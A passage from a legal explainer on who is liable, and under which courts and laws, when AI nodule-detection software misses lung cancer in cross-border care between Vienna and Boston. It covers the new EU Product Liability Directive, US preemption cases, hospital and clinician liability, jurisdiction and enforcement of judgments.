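- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The rule on safety requirements could matter in variant (c), where the Vienna doctor uses the American tool online. The tool has no CE mark, so its manufacturer broke EU device law if it offered the tool in Austria. The manufacturer would reply that a missing certificate is a paperwork fault and doesn't show that the software works badly. That reply is weaker if the company never did the clinical evaluation that EU law requires, because the evaluation is meant to check whether the tool finds nodules.

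Finally, she must prove that the defect caused her injury. The court presumes this if the harm is typical of the defect, and a late diagnosis is typical of a tool that misses nodules. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and adds that a claimant can show this difficulty without having to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the cancer had already spread by the first scan.

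### Updates and other defences

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. The European Parliament and Council have removed this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If an update makes a working nodule detector miss nodules, the manufacturer is liable for the updated version.

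A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to maintain safety. Suppose a scanner company changes its image processing and the nodule finder's scores drop. (The reverse happened with the mammography tool in Scotland.) The nodule finder's manufacturer knows about the problem and does nothing. The directive's wording seems to cover this, but the recital explaining the rule is mostly about cybersecurity, so the manufacturer could argue for a narrower reading. A manufacturer that supplies the update is not liable if the hospital fails to install it.

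Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is probably weak when a tool fails on a new scanner, because published studies have documented such failures for years.

If a defective tool and a careless radiologist both contributed to the late diagnosis, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the radiologist under national law. Contract terms can't limit her rights. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the responsible company. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

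### Where and when the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this date from "after 9 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A tool on sale in Austria since 2024 would therefore remain under the old law until its manufacturer modified it substantially, which would make it count as a new product. Routine updates don't have this effect. In the next few years, many patients will have claims under the old law without knowing it, because they have no reason to know when a tool first went on sale.

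Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry took comments on its draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) by the Austrian software developer Januschewsky.

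The delay matters to a patient in Vienna because a directive binds member states, and she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company until Austria has adopted it. Austrian judges would have to interpret the 1988 act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, but the act defines a product as a physical object, which is hard to apply to cloud software. If she lost her claim because of the delay, she might be able to seek compensation from the Austrian state.

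National laws will also differ slightly. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that the defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will generally keep it. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for patients to rely on the presumptions in complex cases, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

Northern Ireland must adopt the new rules too, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", so it is doubtful whether it covers software that a hospital uses online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, and new technology was one of the main reasons.

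### Importers and authorised representatives

A patient may struggle to enforce a judgment against a manufacturer outside the EU, so the directive also makes companies within the EU liable. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are both strictly liable for a defective product, and the patient has to prove the same things as in a claim against the manufacturer. The representative's liability is stricter under the directive than under device law.

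If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the patient can turn to a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships goods for others. A distributor is liable if it can't name its own supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of the patient's request. Austria's existing act similarly makes the importer liable alongside the manufacturer, and makes suppliers liable if neither can be identified (*§ 1 PHG Haftung*, in the legal database JUSLINE).

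These rules work better for scanners than for cloud software. When a doctor in Vienna subscribes directly to nodule-detection software that runs on a server in Virginia, no company stores or packs the product, and there may be no importer. A manufacturer that ignores device law probably won't have an authorised representative either, so the patient is most likely to lack a defendant in the EU when the manufacturer has already broken the law.

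### A tool that was never marketed in the EU

In variant (b), the manufacturer sold its tool to a clinic in Boston, which used it there on a scan from Vienna. The new directive probably doesn't apply, because the software never left the United States and only a report reached Austria. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the Union market, and putting into service as the first commercial use "in the Union" of a product that nobody had placed on the market before.

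Article 6(2) of the Medical Device Regulation covers the clinic's use of the tool even though the tool is not on the EU market. The woman could argue that this use should also count as putting the tool into service for the purposes of compensation. But the Product Liability Directive has no similar provision, and its legislators knew about the device regulation, which they cited in the recitals. Even if a court accepted her argument, the Boston clinic would be the one that had put the tool into service, and the manufacturer could still show that it had not.

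EU law therefore applies three different tests to the same reading. The test in device law is who receives the service, in the AI Act where the output is used, and in product liability law where the product is supplied or used. In variant (b), an Austrian authority could object to the use of the tool even though the woman would have no strict liability claim under EU law.

Variant (c) is different because the doctor uses the tool in Vienna. If the manufacturer sells her a subscription, it supplies software for use on the Union market and is strictly liable for defects. This may not hold if she used a VPN to get around a block. In variant (a), both the patient and the tool are in Boston, so the directive doesn't apply.

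### Hospitals and clinics

The directive does not apply to services as such, and a diagnosis is a service. A clinic that uses someone else's defective tool is therefore not strictly liable under EU law. The patient usually has to prove that the clinic was careless, for example by buying an unsuitable tool, ignoring the instructions or never testing the tool on scans from Vienna. The clinic usually argues that it chose a cleared product, trained its staff and had no sign of a problem.

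The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Thomas Dutrueux* (2011). In 2000, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned Dutrueux during an operation at the university hospital in Besançon, France. The hospital had not made the mattress, but French law makes public hospitals liable for equipment that fails during treatment, without proof that they were careless. The hospital argued that the 1985 product liability directive ruled out this principle.

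The Court disagreed, holding that a hospital that uses a product while treating a patient is providing a service, so the directive does not govern its liability. Member states may therefore require hospitals to compensate patients even when the hospitals are not at fault, in addition to the producer's liability (Agence Europe, *Hospital care outside EU defective products liability rules*). France's highest administrative court then upheld the order that the hospital compensate the patient (Conseil d'État, *CHU de Besançon*, 2012).

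The Court decided the case under the old directive, but its reasoning should also hold under the new one, which still excludes services. A patient's rights therefore depend on the country where the hospital is. If nodule-detection software misses a nodule in a French public hospital, the patient may not have to prove that anyone was careless, provided the French courts accept that a missed nodule is an equipment failure. Austrian hospitals are generally liable only for fault.

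A hospital that builds its own tool is a manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, which includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". Unlike the device regulation, the directive has no exemption for in-house tools. If a Vienna hospital trains its own nodule finder and uses it on patients, it may be strictly liable for defects, which it would not be if it had bought the tool from a company.

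If the Vienna hospital in variant (b) agreed to diagnose the woman and sent her scan to Boston as part of that work, it is probably also liable for the Boston radiologist's carelessness. Under the Austrian civil code, anyone who uses other people to perform a contract is liable for their fault as if it were their own. The hospital could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen the clinic carefully. This rule does not clearly cover a software failure when no human was at fault, and legal scholars disagree about whether it should.

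### The individual clinician

A patient who sues a radiologist over a missed nodule must prove that the radiologist fell below the professional standard, which may differ between countries, and that this failure caused her injury. The radiologist will usually argue that a competent colleague could have missed it too.

*Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* (Geny, Andres and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between tools by their degree of autonomy. If the software only supports a decision, the radiologist who makes it bears the risk. If the software works autonomously, a court might treat it like an employee and hold the supervising radiologist or the institution responsible for its mistakes. This second idea is still a proposal, and it is hard to apply because courts would have to decide what counts as negligence by a machine.

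The paper also describes how French law divides responsibility when one doctor asks another for a remote opinion. The doctor who asks remains independent, and the one who answers has to consider the limits of working at a distance. If both make mistakes, both can be liable. In variant (b), a Boston radiologist who overlooks the nodule and a Vienna doctor who ignores the patient's bloody cough could each have to pay.

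### Telemedicine platforms

The liability of a company that runs a platform between the hospital and the clinic depends on its role. If it employs the radiologists or promises the hospital a finished report, it provides the medical service and faces the same claims as a clinic. If it only transfers the images, the patient has to show that the company's own mistake harmed her, for example by compressing the scan until the nodule was no longer visible. The company's usual defence is that it merely connected the parties and left medical decisions to the doctors.

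A platform that sells AI software under its own brand counts as a manufacturer under the new directive, even if another company wrote the software. This matters in variant (d), because the woman may know only the name on the app. An app store that sells the app for someone else is liable only if an average consumer would think that the store, or a trader under its control, provides the app, and the store then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month.

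The patient's own conduct matters more in variant (d) than in the others. If the app told her to see a doctor about a persistent cough and she didn't, a court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

### How American law treats the same defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. *The Shape of the Elephant for Digital Home Diagnostics* (Cohen, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) includes a chapter by David Simon and Aaron Kesselheim on devices that monitor patients at home. Most of the rules it describes would also apply to a nodule finder. A patient can sue the manufacturer for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. She can also claim strict liability for a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, but American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product for this purpose.

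To prove a design defect, patients often have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The woman might argue that a lower threshold would have caught her nodule. The manufacturer would reply that the extra false alarms would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. A jury might have to decide whether the company chose the right threshold.

Massachusetts does not recognise strict liability in tort for defective products. Patients there rely on a similar claim for breach of warranty. That claim applies to goods, so they also face the question of whether software counts as goods. A separate question is whether Massachusetts law would govern the woman's claim.

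Under the **learned intermediary doctrine**, a manufacturer that supplies a prescription product must warn the doctor, not the patient, about its risks. The maker of a radiology tool would argue that it met this duty by telling radiologists that the software performs poorly on thick slices. The doctrine would not help the seller of the consumer app in variant (d), because there is no doctor to warn.

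The type of FDA approval can also decide the case. Federal law prevents states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Supreme Court has ruled on when a patient's lawsuit would impose such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker, which had 510(k) clearance, failed and she needed emergency surgery. The U.S. Supreme Court let her claims proceed, mainly because the FDA had only found the device equivalent to an older one and had not required a particular design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval.

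*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. Because the device had premarket approval, the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claims against its manufacturer. The FDA had approved that specific design and label as safe and effective, so a jury that found the design defective would in effect be demanding a different one.

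A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim over a device with premarket approval, in which the state rule matches a federal requirement that the manufacturer broke. She might sue if the company changed its software in a way that the FDA had never authorised. Courts disagree about how broad this exception is. Simon and Kesselheim expected De Novo devices to be treated the same way as 510(k) devices, though no court had yet decided the question when they wrote.

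Nearly all American clinical AI has a 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* usually applies. Manufacturers that go through this lighter review spend less to reach the market but are easier to sue.

The table shows what happens if the same faulty update makes a nodule finder miss nodules on one brand of scanner.

| How the patient encountered the tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| In the US, with 510(k) clearance | She can sue the manufacturer under state law, but software may not count as a product |
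| In the US, with premarket approval | Federal law blocks most claims, unless the update broke a federal requirement |
| In an EU country that has adopted the new directive, with a tool first supplied after 8 December 2026 | The manufacturer is strictly liable, and she can use the presumptions |
| In Austria, with a tool first supplied before that date | The old act applies, and may not cover software |
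| In a French public hospital | The hospital may also have to pay without fault |
| In Austria, with a tool that ran only in Boston | EU strict liability probably doesn't apply; American law might |

### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over its return

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help a patient prove that a clinic or radiologist was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. According to Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, the directive would have given claimants access to evidence. It would also have let courts presume a causal link if someone had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the AI's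 output. Without it, patients depend on national negligence law, which varies by country.

The loss of the 2022 proposal matters less for radiology than it may seem. One of its recitals excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision, on the grounds that such mistakes are no harder to trace than ordinary ones. Variants (a) to (c) are all cases of this kind. The proposal would have been more useful to patients whose scans no radiologist had read.

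On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on this year's changes to the AI Act, replied that the act already gives the EU a full set of rules, some of which don't apply yet, and that Europe needs less regulation.

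Kokalari has a point about timing, since nobody knows yet how well the new rules will work. But the AI Act is meant to prevent harm and gives an injured patient no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison also overlooks the main gap, because the Product Liability Directive will soon treat software much like a phone charger. The stronger argument for a new law is that patients can be harmed without any product defect, such as when a hospital uses a sound tool carelessly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discussed with Jahangir (2026) how difficult it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system.

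### Who can blame whom in variant (b)

The table assumes that the Vienna hospital sent the scan to Boston through a telemedicine platform.

| Defendant | What the woman must prove | Usual defence | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A defect, or carelessness in design or warnings, under American state law | The tool performed as its label promised, and nobody cleared it for Austrian scans | The radiologist, for not searching the scan; the clinic, for not testing the tool |
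| Importer or authorised representative | That one exists, which is unlikely here | Nobody supplied the tool in the EU | The manufacturer |
| Boston clinic | Its own carelessness, or that it answers for the radiologist | It used a cleared tool and a qualified radiologist | The manufacturer; the radiologist; the hospital, for poor images |
| Boston radiologist | A reading below the professional standard | Competent colleagues could have missed the nodule | The manufacturer; the hospital, for not sending earlier scans |
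| Telemedicine platform | That it provided the reading, or damaged or delayed the images | It only connected the parties | The clinic; the hospital |
| Vienna hospital | That it owed her a diagnosis and someone working for it was careless, or that it was careless itself | Nobody was careless | The clinic; the manufacturer |

Several of these defendants may be at fault at once. The tool may have performed badly on Austrian scans, the clinic may never have tested it on them, and the radiologist may have looked only at the marked spots. The woman may still be able to recover her full damages. In Massachusetts, for example, defendants who together cause a single injury are each liable for all of it. But she could fail to prove her case against any of them if each persuades the court that its own part made no difference.

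Madeira and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by who controlled a risk and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for design and validation, the organisations that use a tool for local testing and training, and clinicians for their judgment about the patient. The proposal is for psychiatry and isn't law anywhere, but it would suit this case well. The clinic decided to use the tool on images from a scanner it had never checked, so it would probably bear a large share of the responsibility.

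### No claim, or a claim that is hard to prove?

Patients can go without compensation after an AI error for very different reasons, though people often call this a liability gap. If the tool performed as well as its label stated, the radiologist searched carefully, and the missed nodule was hard to see, nobody is liable, as would be the case without AI. A country that wants to compensate such patients needs an insurance or compensation scheme, because stricter rules on fault or defects would not help.

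Variant (b) could also leave a true gap specific to cross-border care. Suppose the tool had a hidden defect that no reasonable test would have revealed, and everyone involved was careful. In an EU country that had adopted the new directive, a patient whose own hospital used the tool could claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, but the woman in variant (b) can't, because the tool stayed in Boston. If an American court decided that software is not a product, she would have no claim against anyone for her injury.

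Most disputes will probably be about proof. A radiologist who looked only at the marked spots would be considered careless in any of these legal systems, but the report won't show that this is what happened. The clinic may have since replaced the software and may not have kept the score the tool gave the nodule. The disclosure rules in the new directive don't apply to negligence claims, so the woman would depend on the ordinary procedure of whichever court hears her case.

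Software has one advantage over a broken pacemaker as evidence. If the clinic has kept the original images and the tool's exact version and settings, an expert can run the tool on those images again and see whether it still misses the nodule. The expert can also test other scans from the same machine to see whether the failure was part of a pattern. A Vienna hospital that sends scans to Boston could require the clinic there to keep these records for as long as a patient can sue.

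## Where can a foreign patient sue, and under which law?

A patient with a claim against a foreign clinic or manufacturer first needs a court with jurisdiction, which is the power to hear her case. That court then uses its own country's rules to choose the applicable law, which may be foreign. If she wins and the defendant refuses to pay, she has to enforce the judgment in a country where the defendant has money or property.

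The woman from Vienna can easily sue the Vienna hospital in Austria. If she sues an American clinic or manufacturer, she will often do better in an American court, even if an Austrian court would hear the case, because an Austrian judgment may be hard to enforce in the United States.

### Which EU courts can hear the claim?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012*, known as the Brussels I recast, determines which EU courts can hear most private claims. A claimant can normally sue in the EU country where the defendant is based. For an injury claim that doesn't depend on a contract, the claimant can also sue an EU defendant where the harmful event occurred. The Court of Justice takes this to include both the place of the mistake and the place of the direct harm. If a radiologist in Munich misread the scan of a patient in Vienna, the patient could sue in Germany or Austria.

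Consumers, meaning people who make a contract for private purposes, can also sue the other party in their own country, even if that party is outside the EU. This applies only if the business works in the consumer's country or directs its activities there. A website that can be opened in that country isn't enough by itself. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice listed signs that a business is seeking foreign customers, including a foreign language or currency, a phone number with an international code and paid search advertising. A Boston clinic with a German-language page for Austrian patients and prices in euros would probably count as directing its activities to Austria.

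It makes no difference in variant (a) that the woman signs the contract in Boston. In *Mühlleitner* (2012), an Austrian woman found a car on a German dealer's website and went to Hamburg to buy it. The Court held that she could still use the consumer rule.

However, the rule works only against the other party to the contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) confirmed this in *Club La Costa*, a timeshare dispute, by refusing to extend the rule to other companies connected with that party. In variant (b) the woman's contract is with the Vienna hospital, so she can't use the rule against the Boston clinic. In (d) she can use it against the app's operator, but not against a separate company that wrote the software.

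For other claims against American defendants, the Brussels I recast leaves jurisdiction to Austrian law. Austria's rule for injury claims depends on where the harmful conduct took place, which in variant (b) was probably Boston. But Austria also lets people sue a foreign defendant wherever in the country it has assets, unless those assets are worth far less than the claim. Money that an Austrian customer owes the defendant counts as an asset. If the Vienna hospital owed the Boston clinic a large unpaid invoice, the woman could therefore, in theory, sue the clinic in Vienna.

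### Which law governs a contract?

The European Union's 2008 Rome I Regulation determines which country's law governs a contract. If a business directs its activities to a consumer's country, that country's law normally governs the contract. Otherwise, the law the parties chose applies or, if they chose none, the law of the service provider's country.

The consumer rule on applicable law often does not protect medical travellers, because it excludes services supplied exclusively outside the consumer's country. The rules on jurisdiction have no such exclusion. In variant (a), a court in Vienna could therefore hear the woman's contract claim against the Boston clinic but have to apply Massachusetts law. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* says that the consumer's court and the consumer's law usually coincide, and that this is desirable because most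 consumer claims are small. A patient who travels for treatment has a larger claim, but her home court may have to apply foreign law.

Much depends on how courts interpret "exclusively". In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v TVP Treuhand*, a dispute over a German trust company's contracts with Austrian investors, Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about the word. The Court of Justice held that the exclusion applies only if consumers can't receive the service in their home country and have to travel abroad for it. A CT scan in Boston clearly requires travel. But if the same contract includes a video consultation before the trip or a follow-up after it, the woman in Vienna receives part of the service at home and has a good argument that Austrian law applies.

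### Which law governs a claim outside contract?

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, covers claims for carelessness and defective products. Article 4 generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the mistake was made. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for example through a contract between the parties.

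It isn't obvious where a late diagnosis causes damage. In variant (b), the woman was in Austria throughout, so Austrian law should govern her claim against the Boston radiologist. In variant (a), the radiologist missed the nodule in Boston, but it grew mostly after she flew home, so she would argue that the damage occurred in Austria. The clinic would reply that she lost her chance of early treatment in Boston and that, in any case, their contract ties the claim to Massachusetts. The contract argument is strong if Massachusetts law also governs the contract.

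Austrian law should also govern a claim against a radiologist in Munich, even though German professional rules bind her under the DrSmile ruling. The directive behind that ruling expressly does not affect which law applies to private claims. The court in Vienna would still consider German safety and conduct rules as part of the facts when judging her work.

Article 5 has a separate rule for products. Unless the injured person and the defendant live in the same country, the court works down this list:

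1. The law of the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred.
2. The law of the country of acquisition.
3. The law of the country where the damage occurred.

Each option applies only if the product was marketed in that country, so a missing approval can indirectly change the applicable law. If a product has a CE mark, its manufacturer is likely to sell it in Austria, and the first option then applies Austrian law to an Austrian patient's claim. Without the mark, the manufacturer usually doesn't sell there, and the list may lead to American law instead.

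The test is whether the tool was marketed in a country, not whether it was approved there. If the manufacturer in variant (c) sells subscriptions to doctors in Vienna without a CE mark, it has still marketed the tool in Austria. It could rely on its home law only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of the tool, or one of the same type, in Austria, which would be difficult to show if it charges Austrian credit cards.

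Suppose the manufacturer sells a CE-marked version of the product in Austria, while the Boston clinic runs the American version on the woman's scan. If Article 5 requires that the American version itself be marketed in Austria, the first option fails. If marketing a product of the same type there is enough, Austrian law applies. The exception for unforeseeable marketing mentions products of the same type, which supports the wider reading.

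In the ordinary version of (b), nobody markets the tool in Austria, where the woman lives and where her cancer grew, so the first and third options fail. The clinic acquired the tool in the United States, where it was on sale, and American law applies if that purchase counts under the second option. But Article 5 doesn't specify who must acquire the product. One can argue that the second option doesn't apply to this woman, who bought nothing, because it is for products that injured people buy themselves.

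If that argument is right, none of the three options applies, and the regulation has no express rule for what happens next. Commentators have proposed three solutions:

- Return to Article 4, which gives Austrian law because the damage occurred in Austria.
- Apply the law of the manufacturer's home country, by analogy with the exception for unforeseeable marketing.
- Look for the country with the closest connection to the case.

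The wording favours Article 4, which applies unless the regulation provides otherwise. But the manufacturer's home law fits the purpose of Article 5 better, since its list generally protects companies from the law of countries where they did no business. The dispute matters less for this woman because, even under Austrian law with the new product liability rules, the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that it never put the tool on the EU market. Austrian law would mainly help her if she could prove that the manufacturer was careless.

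*Doctors Without Borders* (2022), a book chapter on eHealth and AI-based medicine, examines whether medical technology companies can set up in whichever jurisdiction suits them best. Under Rome II, a company gains little by moving its headquarters if it still sells to Austrian patients, and much more by staying out of the Austrian market.

### Suing in the United States

American courts need personal jurisdiction over a defendant. They have it over a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its main place of business, whatever the claim is about. In other states, the claim must relate to business the company chose to do there. If the manufacturer is based in California, the woman can sue it there in every variant. In (a) and (b) she can probably also sue it in Massachusetts, because it sold the tool to the Boston clinic. The sale in (c) was to a doctor in Vienna and has no connection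 with Massachusetts.

A foreign manufacturer is harder to sue. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there, because it had sold through an American distributor without targeting New Jersey. If an Austrian company's software misread a Boston patient's scan, the company might use the same argument.

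Even when it has jurisdiction, an American court can dismiss a case if a foreign court is much more suitable, under a doctrine called **forum non conveniens**. The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), arose from a plane crash in Scotland that killed the pilot and five passengers, all from Scotland. Piper had built the plane in Pennsylvania, and another American company had made its propellers. The passengers' representative sued both companies in the United States and admitted doing so partly because American law was more favourable.

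The Supreme Court allowed the dismissal. It held that a court should give a foreign claimant's choice of an American court less weight than a local claimant's, and that less favourable law abroad is not usually a reason to keep the case unless the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy. The manufacturers could not bring the pilot's estate or the charter company into the American case, and the Court held that this burden was enough to support dismissal. It added that resolving all the claims in one trial would be far more convenient.

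Variant (c) is the most similar to *Piper*. The patient, her doctor and the scanner are in Vienna, and the manufacturer would have difficulty bringing the doctor into an American case. The patient could answer that the software's records and developers are in the United States. Dismissal is less likely in (a), because the scan, the radiologist and the tool are all in Boston. Variant (b) falls in between. Courts often attach conditions to a dismissal, such as the defendant's promise to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction and not to rely on a time limit that has expired there.

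A Massachusetts court that keeps the case will choose the law under the state's own rules, not Rome II. For injury claims, it generally starts with the place of injury, then considers whether another place has a more significant relationship to the dispute. In *Cosme v. Whitin Machine Works* (1994), a machine from a Massachusetts manufacturer injured a man in Connecticut, where he lived. Connecticut law would have barred the claim as too old, but the court applied Massachusetts law. The woman could cite this decision to argue for Massachusetts law, although her case also involves an Austrian hospital and scan.

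### Patients who sued in England

English courts have been more willing to hear claims about injuries abroad. In January 2010, Lady Brownlie was seriously injured and her husband died in a car crash in Egypt, on a guided tour she had booked through her hotel. In *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC v Lady Brownlie* (2021), four of the five UK Supreme Court judges held that the harm she suffered in England after the accident was enough for her injury claim to pass the relevant test for serving a defendant abroad. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought all the damage had occurred in Egypt.

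A claimant must also have a reasonable prospect of success and show that England is the appropriate place for the case. Egyptian law governed Lady Brownlie's claims, but at that early stage the court could presume that Egyptian law was similar to English law on the relevant points. Canadian courts take a narrower approach to harm suffered after the patient returns home, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *United Kingdom Supreme Court Expands Reach of English Jurisdiction*.

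If a Boston clinic missed an English patient's cancer, she could rely on *Brownlie* when seeking to sue in England, because she would suffer much of the harm there. If she had travelled to Boston, the clinic would probably argue that Massachusetts was a more appropriate place for the trial, since its staff and records were there.

*Clarke v Kalecinski* shows how the three stages work for a medical traveller. Laura Clarke found a Polish cosmetic surgery clinic through an English-language website with prices in pounds. She saw the surgeon in London and had breast and thigh surgery in Poland in January 2015. Three of the four surgical sites became infected, and she returned to England with acute sepsis. She sued the surgeon, the clinic and the clinic's insurer in London.

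In *Clarke v Kaleciński*, a patient sued a surgeon, a clinic and the clinic's insurer in England. The EU's consumer rules still applied there at the time, and the surgeon and clinic accepted that she could sue them there. English law governed the contract, and Polish law governed her injury claim outside the contract. Foster (2022) found all three defendants liable, but the clinic's policy limited what the insurer owed to at most 200,000 zloty, about £38,500. In a note on the case, *Clarke v Kalecinski* (2023), barristers at 1 Crown Office Row value the claim at around four times that amount and doubt that she could collect anything from the surgeon or the clinic.

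The judge also treated the website's statements about the surgeon's British registration and training as promises in the contract, so the surgeon had to meet British standards. A clinic that attracts English patients by advertising its AI could face a similar argument. If its website promises that two radiologists check every scan alongside the software, and only one checks a patient's scan, that patient could claim for breach of contract.

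Lisa Pal had less success suing a Belgian clinic after breast surgery. The surgeon argued that her contract was with the clinic, and the clinic argued that it was with the surgeon. The court found a good arguable case for a contract with the surgeon but not with the clinic, so it had no jurisdiction over the clinic, 1 Crown Office Row reports. A patient who buys an AI-assisted second opinion could have the same problem if the platform, the clinic and the radiologist each name one of the others as her provider.

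Since Brexit, English law has kept its own version of the consumer rule. The law firm Stewarts mentions an English-language website and a British phone number as signs that a clinic targeted people in the UK. Some patients can avoid a foreign defendant by suing whoever sold them the trip. In *An update on medical tourism claims*, Smith (2026), who acted for the claimants, describes a High Court case against the business Get Slim in Turkey. The case concerned the death of a 26-year-old and the use of package travel rules in a clinical negligence claim.

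### When contract clauses fail

Clinics and apps often use standard terms to choose a court, a law or private arbitration. If the EU consumer rule on jurisdiction applies, a clause that sends every dispute to Boston doesn't stop the woman from suing in Vienna. She can give up that right only after the dispute has arisen, though a clause agreed earlier may let her sue in additional courts. If the clinic never sought Austrian patients, the consumer rule doesn't apply and the clause is much more likely to be enforced.

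Under Rome I, a choice-of-law clause can't deprive a consumer of the mandatory protections of her home country's law. Bird & Bird's *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon EU Sàrl* describes an Austrian consumer association's challenge to a clause choosing Luxembourg law in Amazon's terms for Austrian consumers. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the false impression that only the chosen law applies. The home-country protections would help the woman in variant (d), because the app reaches her at home. They probably wouldn't help in (a), where she receives the whole service in Boston.

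The consumer rule on applicable law doesn't always favour the patient. In *Club La Costa*, a Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it could ignore the law of the consumer's home when another law suited him better. The CJEU said no and held that the business can rely on the consumer's home law too. *The CJEU in Club La Costa (Part 2)* (European Association of Private International Law, 2023) discusses the case.

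Under Rome II, a clinic can't use a form signed before treatment to choose the law for a patient's non-contractual claims, because advance agreements are valid only if all parties are acting commercially and negotiate them freely. The patient and clinic can agree on a law after the injury.

Austrian law lets a business and a consumer agree to arbitrate only after their dispute has arisen, so an arbitration clause in an app's terms would be unenforceable there. American courts, by contrast, generally enforce these clauses if the customer had fair notice of them. In *Kauders v. Uber* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce one because Uber's app had not given users reasonable notice of its terms. Uber then changed the screens that presented its terms, and in *Good v. Uber* (2024) the same court sent a badly injured passenger to arbitration.

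Arbitration makes more sense between the Vienna hospital and the Boston clinic. Austria and the United States have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. If the hospital compensates the woman, it could use arbitration to recover the money from the clinic. The arbitration clause in their contract wouldn't normally bind her, because she never agreed to it.

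### Enforcing the judgment

A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without any special procedure, even if the defendant is American. If the woman wins in Vienna against an American manufacturer, she can seek payment from the manufacturer's bank account in Ireland. She can't automatically claim the assets of an Irish subsidiary, because a subsidiary is a separate company.

Enforcement is much less certain if the manufacturer's only assets are in the United States. No treaty between Austria and the United States covers ordinary civil judgments, and each American state has its own rules. Massachusetts has traditionally been one of the few states that can refuse a foreign judgment if the other country doesn't recognise Massachusetts judgments. Austria generally enforces foreign judgments only if a treaty or official regulation guarantees that the other country will do the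 same, and none covers Massachusetts. The Boston clinic would therefore have a good argument against paying an Austrian judgment. A manufacturer in California couldn't use that argument, because California doesn't require the other country to recognise its judgments.

American courts also check whether the foreign court had a fair basis for jurisdiction. A Vienna judgment would be easy to challenge if the court's jurisdiction depended only on an unpaid invoice. If the woman instead wins in Boston against a clinic with money there, she doesn't need to enforce a foreign judgment.

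England and the EU now recognise many of each other's judgments under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which took effect in the UK on 1 July 2025 and covers cases started after that. For a non-contractual claim over physical injury, the convention normally requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. An English patient who had surgery in Poland may be able to sue in England under *Brownlie* because she suffered harm at home, but the English judgment may fail this test. To enforce it in Poland, she would then need to rely on another ground under the convention or on Polish national law. The United States signed the convention in 2022 but has not ratified it.

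### The four variants

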